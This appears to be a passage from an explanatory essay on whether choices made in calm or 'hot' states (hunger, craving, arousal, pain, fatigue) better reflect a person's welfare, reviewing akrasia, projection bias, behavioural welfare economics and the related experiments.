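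Knowing how bad a moment is does not settle what to do about it. A patient ten minutes into a procedure cannot add up its total pain, because they do not know how long the pain will last or what it will spare them later. Kahneman and colleagues also limited their theory to cases where someone has separately judged that experienced utility is the right criterion. A woman in labour who asks for the anaesthesia she had planned to refuse is the best authority on her pain, but she may have planned to refuse it for reasons unrelated to pain. *Back to Kahneman* argues that even where feeling is all that matters, the measure must capture every relevant aspect of it, and the episode must be independent of any others it might be combined with. Perhaps few episodes meet both conditions.

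### Arpaly's argument for acting against one's judgement

Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement "akrasia", and people generally assume that it is irrational. Nomy Arpaly challenged this assumption in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000). One of her cases, which *acting rationally* (2019) summarises, concerns Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry. Whenever Emily thinks it over, she concludes that she should finish her doctorate. But she is dissatisfied and has lost her motivation, with good reason, since her talents lie elsewhere and the programme does not suit her interests. These facts affect her feelings, but she never considers them when she deliberates. One day the feelings become too much and she quits on impulse. She may even call the decision irrational. She understands why she was so unhappy only years later, when she is settled in another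 job.

Arpaly held that Emily was more rational to quit than she would have been to stay. The thought behind such arguments, as Hinchman (2012) put it in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, is that if acting rationally means responding to one's reasons, people can do so through emotions and habits as well as deliberation. Emily's impulse to quit had better grounds than her considered verdict, because the verdict left out the most important facts about her situation, while her unhappiness was a response to them.

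One objection is that Emily's good decision looks like luck, because she could not have stated her reasons on the day she quit her doctorate. Arpaly replied that people often act for reasons without deliberating. We call a tennis player brilliant for a shot she had no time to think about. People also change their minds after long exposure to evidence without deliberately weighing it, which Arpaly called "dawning". These examples show that someone can respond to reasons they have not spelled out, but not that any given impulse does so. The tennis player has also had years of practice and immediate feedback, whereas most people who consider leaving a doctorate have had little practice at making that decision.

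In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue* that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, Arpaly wrote that following one's best judgement can sometimes make a person "significantly irrational, while acting akratically would make her only trivially so". She did not propose a rule that the heated preference should win, and she denied advising anyone to act against their judgement. Nobody could follow such advice, because a person who decides to disregard their best judgement has formed a new one.

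Hinchman thought that akrasia could never be rational but that Arpaly had noticed something important. In his view, it is irrational to judge that you ought to do something while failing to intend it. Emily can resolve this conflict by committing herself to the doctorate or by giving up the judgement that she should finish it. Her persistent failure to commit can be a good reason to mistrust that judgement and drop it, but dropping it out of forgetfulness or rebelliousness would not count as reasoning. An impulse can therefore justify reconsidering a plan, but it is still irrational to act on the impulse while endorsing the plan.

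*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) defends the more permissive view that a person can hold two best judgements at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and rationally act on the less comprehensive one. On this view, our planner could rationally eat the crisps even if the case for eating them isn't the stronger one.

Emily's unhappiness also differs from hunger at ten o'clock because it built up in response to facts about her life as a whole. To extend Arpaly's argument to a hot state, a defender has to show that the feeling arose from facts that bear on the choice. Hunger can meet this test. If the planner is ravenous every evening because the diet is too strict, the hunger is a response to a real fault in the plan. A phobia is the opposite case. As Loewenstein noted, people with phobias typically know that what they fear is harmless, but the fear stops them from acting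 on that knowledge.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction is a harder case, because the urge can be very strong while the benefit of satisfying it is small. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that separate brain processes govern how much people are drawn to a reward and how much they enjoy it. Their 2024 review of the evidence since then, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, uses "wanting" in quotation marks for a pull towards rewards that depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that cues such as the sight of a drug can trigger. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this from ordinary wanting, which it describes as a conscious desire with a definite goal.

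The first evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of some rats. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the rats pursued food harder but showed no sign of enjoying it more. In people, suppressing dopamine reduces the desire for rewards, including drugs, but not the enjoyment of them.

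Robinson and Berridge also described a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose produced no pleasure, arousal or measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Such a choice is evidence that the users felt a pull towards the drug, but not that anything else made the drug worth having.

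According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to drug cues, and this can last for years. "Wanting" grows while enjoyment stays the same or declines, which would explain why some people who expect little pleasure from the drug still relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Stress, appetite and emotional excitement can increase the "wanting" further. If the theory is right, a hot state can strengthen an urge without making it more rewarding to satisfy.

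Robinson and Berridge were reviewing their own theory, and not everyone accepts it as a full account of addiction. Opponent-process theorists hold that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If they are right, craving is better evidence of benefit than the cocaine study suggests, because the drug brings relief. Robinson and Berridge agreed that many people take drugs for relief, but argued that distress cannot be the main cause, since people also relapse without it. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, a recent paper, calls their theory "useful, but incomplete" because it neglects the processes that normally limit motivation. That criticism does not undermine the distinction between wanting and liking.

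The claim about bodily needs holds for thirst, exhaustion and pain but not for every craving, since a cue and a history of drug use can produce an urge without a bodily need. The claim about direct knowledge is also true only in a narrower form. People in pain are already having the experience they describe, whereas people who crave a drug know how unpleasant the craving is but can only predict how much they will enjoy the drug's effects. The strength of the urge is a poor measure of that enjoyment. Hunger falls between the two, because food does taste better to hungry people.

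The preference a person has in the hot state should not always prevail, because a preference can grow stronger while the benefit of satisfying it shrinks. It may still be the better guide in a particular case, as Emily's was, but its strength alone doesn't show that it is.

### Costs that come later

In the projection bias model, people in a hot state have limited knowledge even when they want things in proportion to how much they will enjoy them. They forecast accurately, however strong the bias, if their future state is the same as their present one. Hungry people therefore value food correctly when they are about to eat it, though the model assumes this rather than proves it. They make errors about what happens after the hunger has passed.

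Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eating the crisps leaves the planner sluggish the next morning, a loss of 4. Someone hungry, who cares about little except food, would count the same sluggishness as a loss of only 1. With α at 0.4, as before, the hungry planner expects a loss of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. The crisps then seem to be worth 10 − 2.8 = 7.2, slightly more than the apple at 7, when their true value is 10 − 4 = 6. The planner knows exactly how good the crisps are to eat and gives the next morning its full weight, so present bias doesn't explain the wrong choice.

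Someone writing a furious email similarly knows how angry they are but underestimates how much the email will embarrass them once they have calmed down. The problem arises only when the harm comes after the state has ended. A person in constant pain who is deciding whether to move to a flat without stairs will live there with the same pain, so the model gives no reason to doubt their forecast.

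## The case for giving neither state the last word

Defenders of calm reflection and defenders of the hot state both think that one state is the better guide to a person's interests. Some economists doubt that the person's choices could ever show which one. If someone plans to eat fruit and later eats crisps, we have observed only that they chose differently at two times. To call one of those choices the real preference, we need a reason beyond the choices themselves.

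### Schelling's rival selves

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Thomas Schelling, an economist who had spent most of his career on bargaining and conflict, described people who act as if two selves took turns in command. He preferred not to say whether there really are two selves, but he noted that people often try to control their own later behaviour much as they would control someone else's.

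In one of Schelling's cases, a man who expects to drink too much at a party asks a friend to use all necessary force to stop him driving home or talking too frankly about his wife and his employer. Once drunk, he releases the friend from the promise and says that his sober self never had the courage to speak up. Schelling observed that people usually feel bound to the sober man, "the one to whom we have to explain our own behavior tomorrow". That explains why the friend sides with the sober man, but it doesn't show that the sober man is right about what should be said at the party.

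Most changes of mood cause no such conflict. Someone with no appetite after breakfast can still order a sensible dinner, because they want the meal to suit the tastes they will have that evening. Schelling compared this person to a referee who treats each passing mood fairly. He then imagined two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch the late film. One makes sure the room has a television, and the other asks for a room without one. Both have predicted their wishes correctly, so a better forecast would not change the second guest's request. Schelling thought that in cases like this there is no referee, only a succession of selves, each with strong views about what should happen while another is in charge.

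Schelling thought some cases were easy. In a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab begs his crew not to burn the stump of his severed leg with a hot iron, even though he knows what will happen if the wound goes untreated. They hold him down anyway. Nobody watching thinks they should have let him go, and Ahab bears them no grudge afterwards. But Schelling admitted that the way he described his easy cases encouraged readers to find them easy. Other cases troubled him more, such as a daughter who starves herself to be thin, or a smoker whose attempts to quit are so likely to fail that it might be better to stop trying.

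Schelling also doubted his own impartiality. He said that the person who sets the alarm clock does fully appreciate how unpleasant it will be to get out of bed, and then added, "But notice: I am not in bed." He wrote only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say. Sidgwick and Brandt presumably wrote while calm too. This makes agreement among people who write about self-control weaker evidence than it looks, though it doesn't refute Sidgwick or Brandt.

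### The inner rational agent

When people choose inconsistently, economists often try to work out what they would have chosen if they had made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) called this "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, identify bad decisions by comparing them with what people would choose without lapses of knowledge or self-control.

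Infante and colleagues argued that this method pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Faults in the shell leave the agent with incomplete information, errors in calculation and decisions that aren't carried out. The economist's job is to work out what the agent wanted. But nobody has explained the psychology of this agent, and rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Slow, deliberate thinking is not an obvious candidate. It evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it. If so, there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

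They tested the idea with an imaginary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagined SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but also has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and remembers every published fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They asked whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

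Infante and colleagues thought that SuperReasoner, even with the facts and flawless logic, might take whichever food is in front. Facts and logic may not determine how much health is worth compared with pleasure, and if they don't, choosing this way breaks no rule of reasoning. If a truly rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and that ranking would not reveal what Joe had wanted all along.

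They made the same point about the snack experiment in Amsterdam. It seems irrational for hunger today to affect what someone orders for next week, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the rational choice.

The critique has more force against some corrections than others. Infante and colleagues accepted that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, because prices can be ranked objectively, but they saw no such ranking of apples and Mars bars. Yet if experienced utility can be measured at all, part of our planner's error resembles the electricity mistake, because the forecast made after lunch can be checked against how much the planner enjoys the crisps at ten. There is no similar check on how much a sluggish morning should count against a pleasant evening.

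### Why consistency doesn't favour the long run

In *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2015) made a related argument against policies meant to save people from their own bad choices. Supporters of such policies deny that real people obey the axioms of rational choice, but still judge people by them. Whitman and Rizzo replied that economists use the axioms because they are useful in models, and that broadly rational people may break them. Even if breaking them were irrational, they argued, this would not entitle a policymaker to pick one of a person's inconsistent preferences and call it the true one.

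This is a problem for anyone who defends the long-run standard on grounds of consistency. In Read and van Leeuwen's example, the healthy option yields 25 and then 200, and the unhealthy one yields 100 each time. Dropping the extra weight on the present makes the person consistent, since they no longer switch to the unhealthy option when it is time to eat. But someone who halved the value of a reward for every period of delay would be consistent too. That person would prefer the unhealthy option by 150 to 125 when it is time to eat, and by 75 to 62.5 one period earlier. A person whose preferences conflict can therefore become consistent by changing either one.

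Supporters of the long-run standard have other reasons for it, such as Sidgwick's equal concern for every part of a life. Whitman and Rizzo's argument shows that these reasons are judgements about how people ought to weigh the parts of their lives, which an economist cannot infer from people's choices. It doesn't show that the reasons are bad.

### How defenders of welfare analysis reply

Some defenders of purification give up the idea of an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is part of a coherent version of the person's attitudes, which doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't determine which attitude to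 revise when there are several ways to make them fit.

Others defend purification as a practical necessity. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed it for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers contradict one another. Bleichrodt and colleagues would estimate how far known biases distorted the answers and then correct for them. They conceded that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, but the doctor still has to do something. In discussing the proposal, Infante and colleagues called this tidying of the data "regularisation". They did not object to it for this purpose, provided that nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

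*Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends a working presumption in favour of people's informed and unbiased judgements. The rule is modest, but anyone who uses it must first decide which judgements are unbiased, and the two sides disagree about that.

The economist Douglas Bernheim answered Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). Years earlier, he and Antonio Rangel had proposed a way to assess welfare without looking for preferences behind people's choices.

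### Bernheim and Rangel's criterion

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a 2008 working paper published as an article in 2009, Bernheim and Rangel suggested that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reveal anything deeper. They proposed following a person's choices where those choices agree and accepting that there is no ranking where they conflict.

To apply the criterion, an economist first separates the outcome from the conditions under which the person chooses it. Bernheim and Rangel called a feature of the choice situation an "ancillary condition" if it may affect behaviour but not how good the outcome is. Examples include the time of the decision and which option is the default. To tell the two apart, they suggested imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car would still be red, so its colour is part of the outcome, but it would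 no longer be true that the person chose it at ten o'clock, so the time of the choice is an ancillary condition.

Bernheim and Rangel counted hunger as part of the outcome, because eating an apple when hungry is a different experience from eating one when full. So every option in our example is a snack that the planner will eat at ten, when hungry. We vary whether the planner chooses it after lunch or on the spot.

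The economist next records what the person chooses from each menu X under each ancillary condition d, written C(X, d), and decides which of these choice situations should count. Call the set of those that count G. Then x ranks above y, written x P\* y, on one condition:

x P\* y if and only if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

In words, the person never chooses y when x is available. They don't have to choose x each time, since they may prefer a third option to both.

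Suppose the planner can have an apple, plain crisps or chilli crisps. The apple and the crisps have the same values as before, including the low forecast for crisps after lunch, and the planner enjoys both kinds of crisps equally. Plain crisps lower the value of the next morning by 1, and chilli crisps, which cause heartburn, lower it by 8. The hungry planner again gives the morning half its weight.

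| Option | Value to the planner after lunch | Value to the planner at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 7 | 7 |
| Plain crisps | 6.8 − 1 = 5.8 | 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 9.5 |
| Chilli crisps | 6.8 − 8 = −1.2 | 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 |

The planner takes the highest-valued option on any menu. They would not choose chilli crisps when an apple was available, either after lunch or at ten, so the apple ranks above chilli crisps. Plain crisps rank above chilli crisps for the same reason. But the planner chooses the apple over plain crisps after lunch and plain crisps over the apple at ten, so neither ranks above the other.

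Bernheim and Rangel proved that the ranking never runs in a circle, even when the choices behind it are badly inconsistent, and that any criterion that settles more comparisons must overrule some choice that counts. In a simple case like this one, their criterion gives the same result as the unanimity test, which O'Donoghue and Rabin rejected because it was too easily blocked. Bernheim and Rangel accepted that drawback. Some people will say the earlier choice is better because temptation is further away, and others will say the later one is better because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel concluded that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

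Bernheim and Rangel thought the planner could not settle the dispute by saying which of the two choices should count. That judgement would raise the same problem, because the planner would have to make it before ten, at a distance from the crisps, and the dispute is about whether judgements made at a distance deserve more trust. Frankfurt's test faces a similar difficulty if the planner applies it only when calm.

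Counting how often a person expresses each preference doesn't show which one should prevail, either. The planner may have favoured fruit on twenty afternoons and crisps on one evening, but an economist can raise either count just by asking more often at that time of day. A rare situation may also be the one in which people judge best.

### Discarding choices based on a misunderstanding

The criterion can rank more options if the economist removes some choices from G. Bernheim and Rangel proposed removing those in which the person misunderstood what was on offer, because they overlooked an option, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly forecast the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic and step into the road. We judge what these visitors want by what they do when they notice which way the cars are coming, and don't conclude from their mistake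 that they want to be run over.

Evidence of a misunderstanding has to come from outside the choice itself, such as a simple test of what the person knew or their later statement that they had overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel also drew on neuroscience, arguing that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when drug cues are present. If so, an economist should discard the hot choices made around those cues and rely on others, such as a commitment the person made in advance.

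The same rule can discard the choice made in the calm state. After lunch, our planner undervalues crisps by 3.2, so that choice rests on a wrong forecast of the consequences. Discarding it leaves only the choice made at ten, which ranks plain crisps above the apple. A better-informed planner would agree with this ranking even after lunch. If a diary of past evenings convinced them that the crisps would be worth 10, they would order the crisps in advance.

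The rule helps less if plain crisps make the next morning worse by 4 instead of 1. The planner still undervalues them after lunch, so the economist discards that choice and keeps the one made at ten, which favours crisps by 8 to 7. But a planner who had read the diary would value the crisps at 10 − 4 = 6 and still order the apple. Once the economist includes this informed choice, the two options are unranked again. The hungry planner understands how the morning will go but gives it less weight, and the rule discards only choices based on misunderstandings. So an economist who discards a mistaken choice without finding out what the person would choose if better informed can get the ranking wrong.

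Sometimes an economist has to discard both choices, because a hungry person may misjudge what they will want the next morning just as a full one misjudges what they will want in the evening. Bernheim and Rangel allowed that when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as in advanced dementia, an economist may have to use the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. Infante and colleagues regarded the whole procedure of discarding suspect choices as close to purification, since it keeps only choices made without impaired reasoning. The procedure does at least require evidence of a specific error, but that evidence is harder to supply than it sounds. The Amsterdam experiment, for instance, could not identify which individuals had misforecast.

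The larger problem with this view is that people who act for others can't always wait for a ranking. Suppose the planner asks an AI assistant after lunch to order an apple for ten o'clock, and at ten asks for plain crisps instead. If nobody can show that either request rests on a misunderstanding, the criterion doesn't settle which one to follow, but the assistant must still act, so its default decides. Following the latest instruction would favour the hungry planner over the calm one, and keeping to the original order would do the reverse. Waiting isn't neutral either, because the hunger may pass before the food arrives.

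## How far calm people underestimate hunger, craving, fear and pain

Dismissing a calm choice as a mistake requires evidence that the forecast behind it was wrong. The easier test is to ask people in different states the same question about the same future situation. If researchers assign the states at random and the answers still differ, the states must have influenced the forecasts. At least one group's forecast is then wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

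A better test also puts people in the situation and records what they do. Without that record, researchers cannot tell whether calm people underestimate a hot state or people in a hot state overestimate it.

Estimating α, the strength of projection bias, requires measuring how much people value something in the hot state, how much they value it in the calm state, and how much people in one state predict they would value it in the other. Most experiments measured only two of these, so they can detect an error but not show what share of the change in value people missed.

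### Thirsty exercisers and opioid patients

Van Boven and colleagues described an experiment at a campus gym, where researchers offered people arriving for at least 20 minutes of hard exercise a bottle of water in return for filling in a short survey. People were randomly assigned to complete it either before or straight after exercising. They read about three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water, and said whether hunger or thirst would trouble them more in the hikers' place. Of those surveyed before exercise, 61 per cent said thirst, compared with 92 per cent of those surveyed afterwards. The share who thought they would regret leaving water behind more than food was 61 per cent in the first group and 88 per cent in the second.

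The study doesn't show that the people who had not yet exercised underrated thirst, because none of them got lost in the woods and found out what would trouble them most. The people leaving the gym may instead have overrated thirst because they were thirsty. In the researchers' statistical model, people who felt thirstier or warmer were more likely to expect to want water, and those who felt hungrier were less likely to. This suggests that both groups were projecting what they felt at the time. Likewise, in a later study in Michigan, people who answered outdoors in winter were more likely than people indoors to predict that a lost hiker would suffer from the cold.

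Patients who take a maintenance drug for opioid dependence allow a similar comparison, because they crave the drug just before each regular dose and much less just after it. Researchers asked such patients how much they would value an extra dose delivered several days later. According to Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, patients who had just taken their regular dose valued the extra one about half as highly as patients who were about to take theirs. The timing of the question did not affect what patients would need several days later, so perfect forecasters would have given the same answer before and after their regular dose.

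Impatience doesn't easily explain the difference. Giordano, Bickel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin and money*, found that deprived patients discounted delayed rewards more steeply. That should have made craving patients value a delayed dose less, yet they valued it more.

Which patients were more mistaken depends on how they would feel when the extra dose arrived. The comfortable patients had undervalued it if they would be craving by then, and the craving patients had overvalued it if they would be comfortable. It helps to know that patients who were craving valued an extra dose at $75 when they could have it at once, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of a 2007 study by Badger and colleagues. The researchers concluded that people with addictions "under-appreciate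 the effects of deprivation when they are not actually deprived". The disagreement between the two groups is good evidence that patients projected their present state, but weaker evidence that the comfortable ones made the larger error.

### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein's own experiment was on sexual arousal. They lent laptops to 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered 33 questions at home by moving a marker between 0 ("no") and 100 ("yes"). In the calm condition, the men answered in their ordinary state. In the other, they first aroused themselves while looking at erotic photographs, and could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75 out of 100 or higher. The main results compare the calm and aroused answers of the 24 men who completed both conditions, at least a day apart.

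The men averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know. They averaged 30 when calm and 51 when aroused on whether they would tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of sex, and 20 and 45 on whether they would keep trying after a date said no. But their average answer on whether a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early was 92 in both states. The men seemed to know the same facts in both states but to act on them less when aroused.

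Ariely and Loewenstein reasoned that a calm man who understood how arousal affected him would have allowed for it in his answers. However, most of the questions did not mention arousal, so a man who imagined himself calm could have been right about what he would do in that state. Ariely and Loewenstein also acknowledged that they had not observed any behaviour, so they could not check their suspicion that the aroused men predicted more accurately.

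Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, also suggested that the aroused men may have stopped reading the questions carefully, because they had to switch between three panels on the screen while keeping themselves aroused. Someone who clicks at random will average about 50. On the questions where arousal should have raised the answers, the calm men averaged 36 and the aroused men 53, so careless answers could have produced much the same result.

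Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments in which 84 and 86 students of both sexes listened to either erotic or neutral stories. The students answered questions about sexual behaviour and about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain. If arousal made people careless or generally uninhibited, both sets of answers should have risen. Only the sexual answers rose, by 0.48 to 0.94 standard deviations for men and women across the two experiments.

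But in both experiments, Imhoff and Schmidt excluded people whose reported arousal did not fit their group, such as those who reported little arousal after reading the erotic stories. This removed 16 people from one sample and 19 from the other. With everyone included, the effect was barely significant in the first experiment and not significant in the second (p = .11). The stories also produced much milder arousal than Ariely and Loewenstein required, averaging 32 out of 100 in the first experiment.

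*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that showed video clips to 91 men and women, found a smaller effect of arousal than Ariely and Loewenstein had. Crosby (2021) cited two further studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. Arousal therefore probably changes what people say they would do, though perhaps by less than the original experiment suggested.

None of these studies compared a calm person's forecast with what the same person later did. Crosby also described experiments in which people took more risks at blackjack after seeing attractive faces or becoming aroused. These experiments measured behaviour, but they show only that arousal influences choices, not that calm people fail to foresee its influence.

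### Forecasts checked against what people did

Van Boven and colleagues ran an experiment comparing people who faced a real offer with people who imagined one. They offered some participants $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Others, in the same room, only imagined the offer and knew they would not have to dance. Of those who imagined it, 31 per cent said they would accept, but only 8 per cent of those who really faced it accepted. The lowest payment people said they would take averaged $21 for an imagined performance and $53 for a real one.

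Part of this gap may have nothing to do with fear, because people who only imagine performing can claim courage without having to show it. But the researchers also asked participants to rate, on nine-point scales, how much they had thought about being judged and how much about the money. Those facing a real performance rated thoughts of being judged 1.86 points higher than thoughts of money, compared with 0.91 points higher for those imagining one. This difference in attention statistically accounted for part of the difference in price. Present bias is an unlikely explanation, since the embarrassment and the payment would come at about the same time.

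People who faced a real performance felt the fear themselves, but they still misjudged how many others it would stop from dancing. They predicted that 31 per cent of the others would dance, close to the 36 per cent predicted by people who only imagined performing.

This experiment also did not test fear of physical danger, which may differ from fear of embarrassment. It does not give a value for α either, because nobody measured what people would charge to dance if they felt no anxiety.

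In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how they would respond to strong craving in a later session. A second group made the same prediction when their craving was low, and a comparison group experienced strong craving without having made a prediction. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting*, Sayette explained that smokers who are not craving "fail to appreciate just how powerful their cravings will be". Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this error, since smokers have felt these cravings many times.

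*Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) cites similar evidence about pain from a 1984 study of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they did not want an anaesthetic this time and later changed their minds. Some may have learned something new during labour, such as that it was lasting longer than last time. Even so, these were real decisions by women who had already been through childbirth.

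### Pain in ice water

To study pain, Read and Loewenstein recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held a hand in water at 2°C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. A control group only saw the bucket and heard what the others had to do. Everyone then considered 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 for putting a hand in the water for one to nine minutes. They believed that a random draw a week later would select one offer, which they would have to carry out if they had accepted it.

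People who had felt the water accepted an average of 4.2 of the 15 offers of money to endure the pain, and people who had not felt the water accepted 9.9. Yet the two groups gave almost identical ratings when Read and Loewenstein asked how intense and how distressing the pain was, or would be. Someone who asks a calm person only how bad an experience will be may therefore not notice that the person is too willing to accept it.

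The control group was small, with about 14 people, judging by the degrees of freedom in Read and Loewenstein's statistical tests. The comparison also reflects past experience of the water more than current discomfort, because many of those who had felt it were comfortable again by the time they chose.

Another comparison comes closer to testing the empathy gap. Read and Loewenstein told some participants to pay attention to the cold and distracted others from it by telling them the study was about manual dexterity. In each group, some people considered the offers right after the pain and others a week later.

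| Instruction during the pain | Offers accepted straight afterwards | Offers accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the cold | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Attend to the dexterity task | 2.6 | 5.6 |

Only the distracted group became significantly more willing to accept pain after a week, as Read and Loewenstein had predicted. They argued that people who attend to a sensation store a description of it, while distracted people mainly register distress, which they cannot feel again later. The result is stronger evidence because they predicted it, but it comes from only 37 people. If their explanation is right, calm people underestimate past pain when they remember little about it except that it was distressing, and may judge it fairly well otherwise.

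Research outside the laboratory is also mixed. Read and Loewenstein noted that most patients rate a past pain about the same when asked again much later, but suspected that some were remembering their earlier answer rather than the pain. They also cited a carefully controlled study in which women remembered labour pain as worse than it had been.

### Whether calm people make the larger error

Calm people may misjudge hot states such as hunger and still forecast as well as people in those states do. Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, tested this with food. People bid on snacks, and the researchers controlled whether they were hungry when they bid and when they ate. Sated people bid 19 cents too little for a snack they would eat when hungry, and hungry people bid 20 cents too much for one they would eat when full.

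Fisher and Rangel traced both errors to how tasty people expected the food to be, while judgements of its healthiness did not seem to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"* quoted their conclusion that the two gaps "ought to be of equal importance in public-policy interventions". The similarity between the two errors fits the idea that people anchor on their present tastes. The Amsterdam snack study also found no significant difference between the two errors.

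Ownership provides another, less bodily test. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Van Boven and colleagues attributed much of this difference to the pain of losing something, so they treated owners as being in a hot state and buyers as being in a calm one. In two of their studies, they gave coffee mugs to people chosen at random. In another, 76 students either owned or could buy a chocolate bar or a highlighter pen. The shares in the table below are the error divided by the difference between the two groups' prices, and are a rough proxy for α.

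| Object and forecast | Buyers' own price | Owners' own price | Buyers' forecast of the owner's price | Owners' forecast of the buyer's price | Share missed by buyers | Share missed by owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, forecasting other people | $1.69 | $5.78 | $4.18 | $3.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Chocolate, forecasting oneself | $1.06 | $2.52 | $1.13 | $1.70 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Highlighter, forecasting oneself | $0.97 | $1.66 | $1.14 | $1.21 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

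The errors were equal with the mugs, but when students forecast their own prices for chocolate and highlighters, buyers missed about twice as much of the difference as owners did. This suggests calm people may sometimes do worse, but each combination of role and object had only about 19 students. Buyers who had just named a low price may also have kept their forecast close to it to seem consistent.

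For food, the errors are about equal, and for ownership the results conflict. The studies of craving and pain did not test whether people in a hot state could predict how they would choose once calm. Even the craving smokers in Sayette's study were making predictions about another session of craving. Calm people may therefore make larger errors than people in craving or pain, but the result for food gives no reason to assume they do.

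### Tiredness and unpleasant work

Fatigue is useful to study because people can get tired in a laboratory and still have dull work left to do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had participants do tedious transcription over several sessions and choose how much to do at various wages, either that day or on a later one.

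Augenblick and Rabin found that participants chose roughly a tenth less work when they had to do it that day. From this, they estimated β, the present-bias weight, at about 0.83. They also paid participants to predict their own future choices accurately. In their predictions, participants showed little awareness that they would choose less work when the day came.

Augenblick and Rabin tested for projection bias by comparing participants' decisions before and after a batch of compulsory tasks. Participants who had just worked were less willing to take on more work, even for a later date, when the tiredness would have gone. Present bias therefore cannot explain the difference. Tired people seem to have expected the later work to feel as unpleasant as work felt at that moment.

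The experiment also suggests an alternative explanation for some broken plans. People may know exactly how tedious the work will be but still mispredict how much they will do because they don't foresee their own present bias.

Misjudging fatigue doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Marc Kaufmann's *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which rested people underestimate how hard work will become and so plan to do more than they will. If they have a single task and each extra hour is worth less than the last, they still stop at the right time, because they keep checking whether the next stretch is worth the effort. But when they have several tasks, they expect to finish them all, so they start with urgent but unimportant ones and end up too tired for the important ones.

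### Coats, cars and gyms

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang studied company records of orders and returns. If cold weather leads people to overvalue a warm coat, they should be more likely to return one they ordered on a cold day. Customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return cold-weather items when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (17°C) lower. The researchers fitted the projection bias model to the data and estimated α at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

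This range is close to the values from the Amsterdam snack study, which is encouraging because the two studies used such different goods and methods. The returns also help to rule out the simple rational explanation that cold days remind people they need a coat, since those people should be more likely to keep it. But cold days might also attract more impulsive customers, who return more of their purchases whatever the weather.

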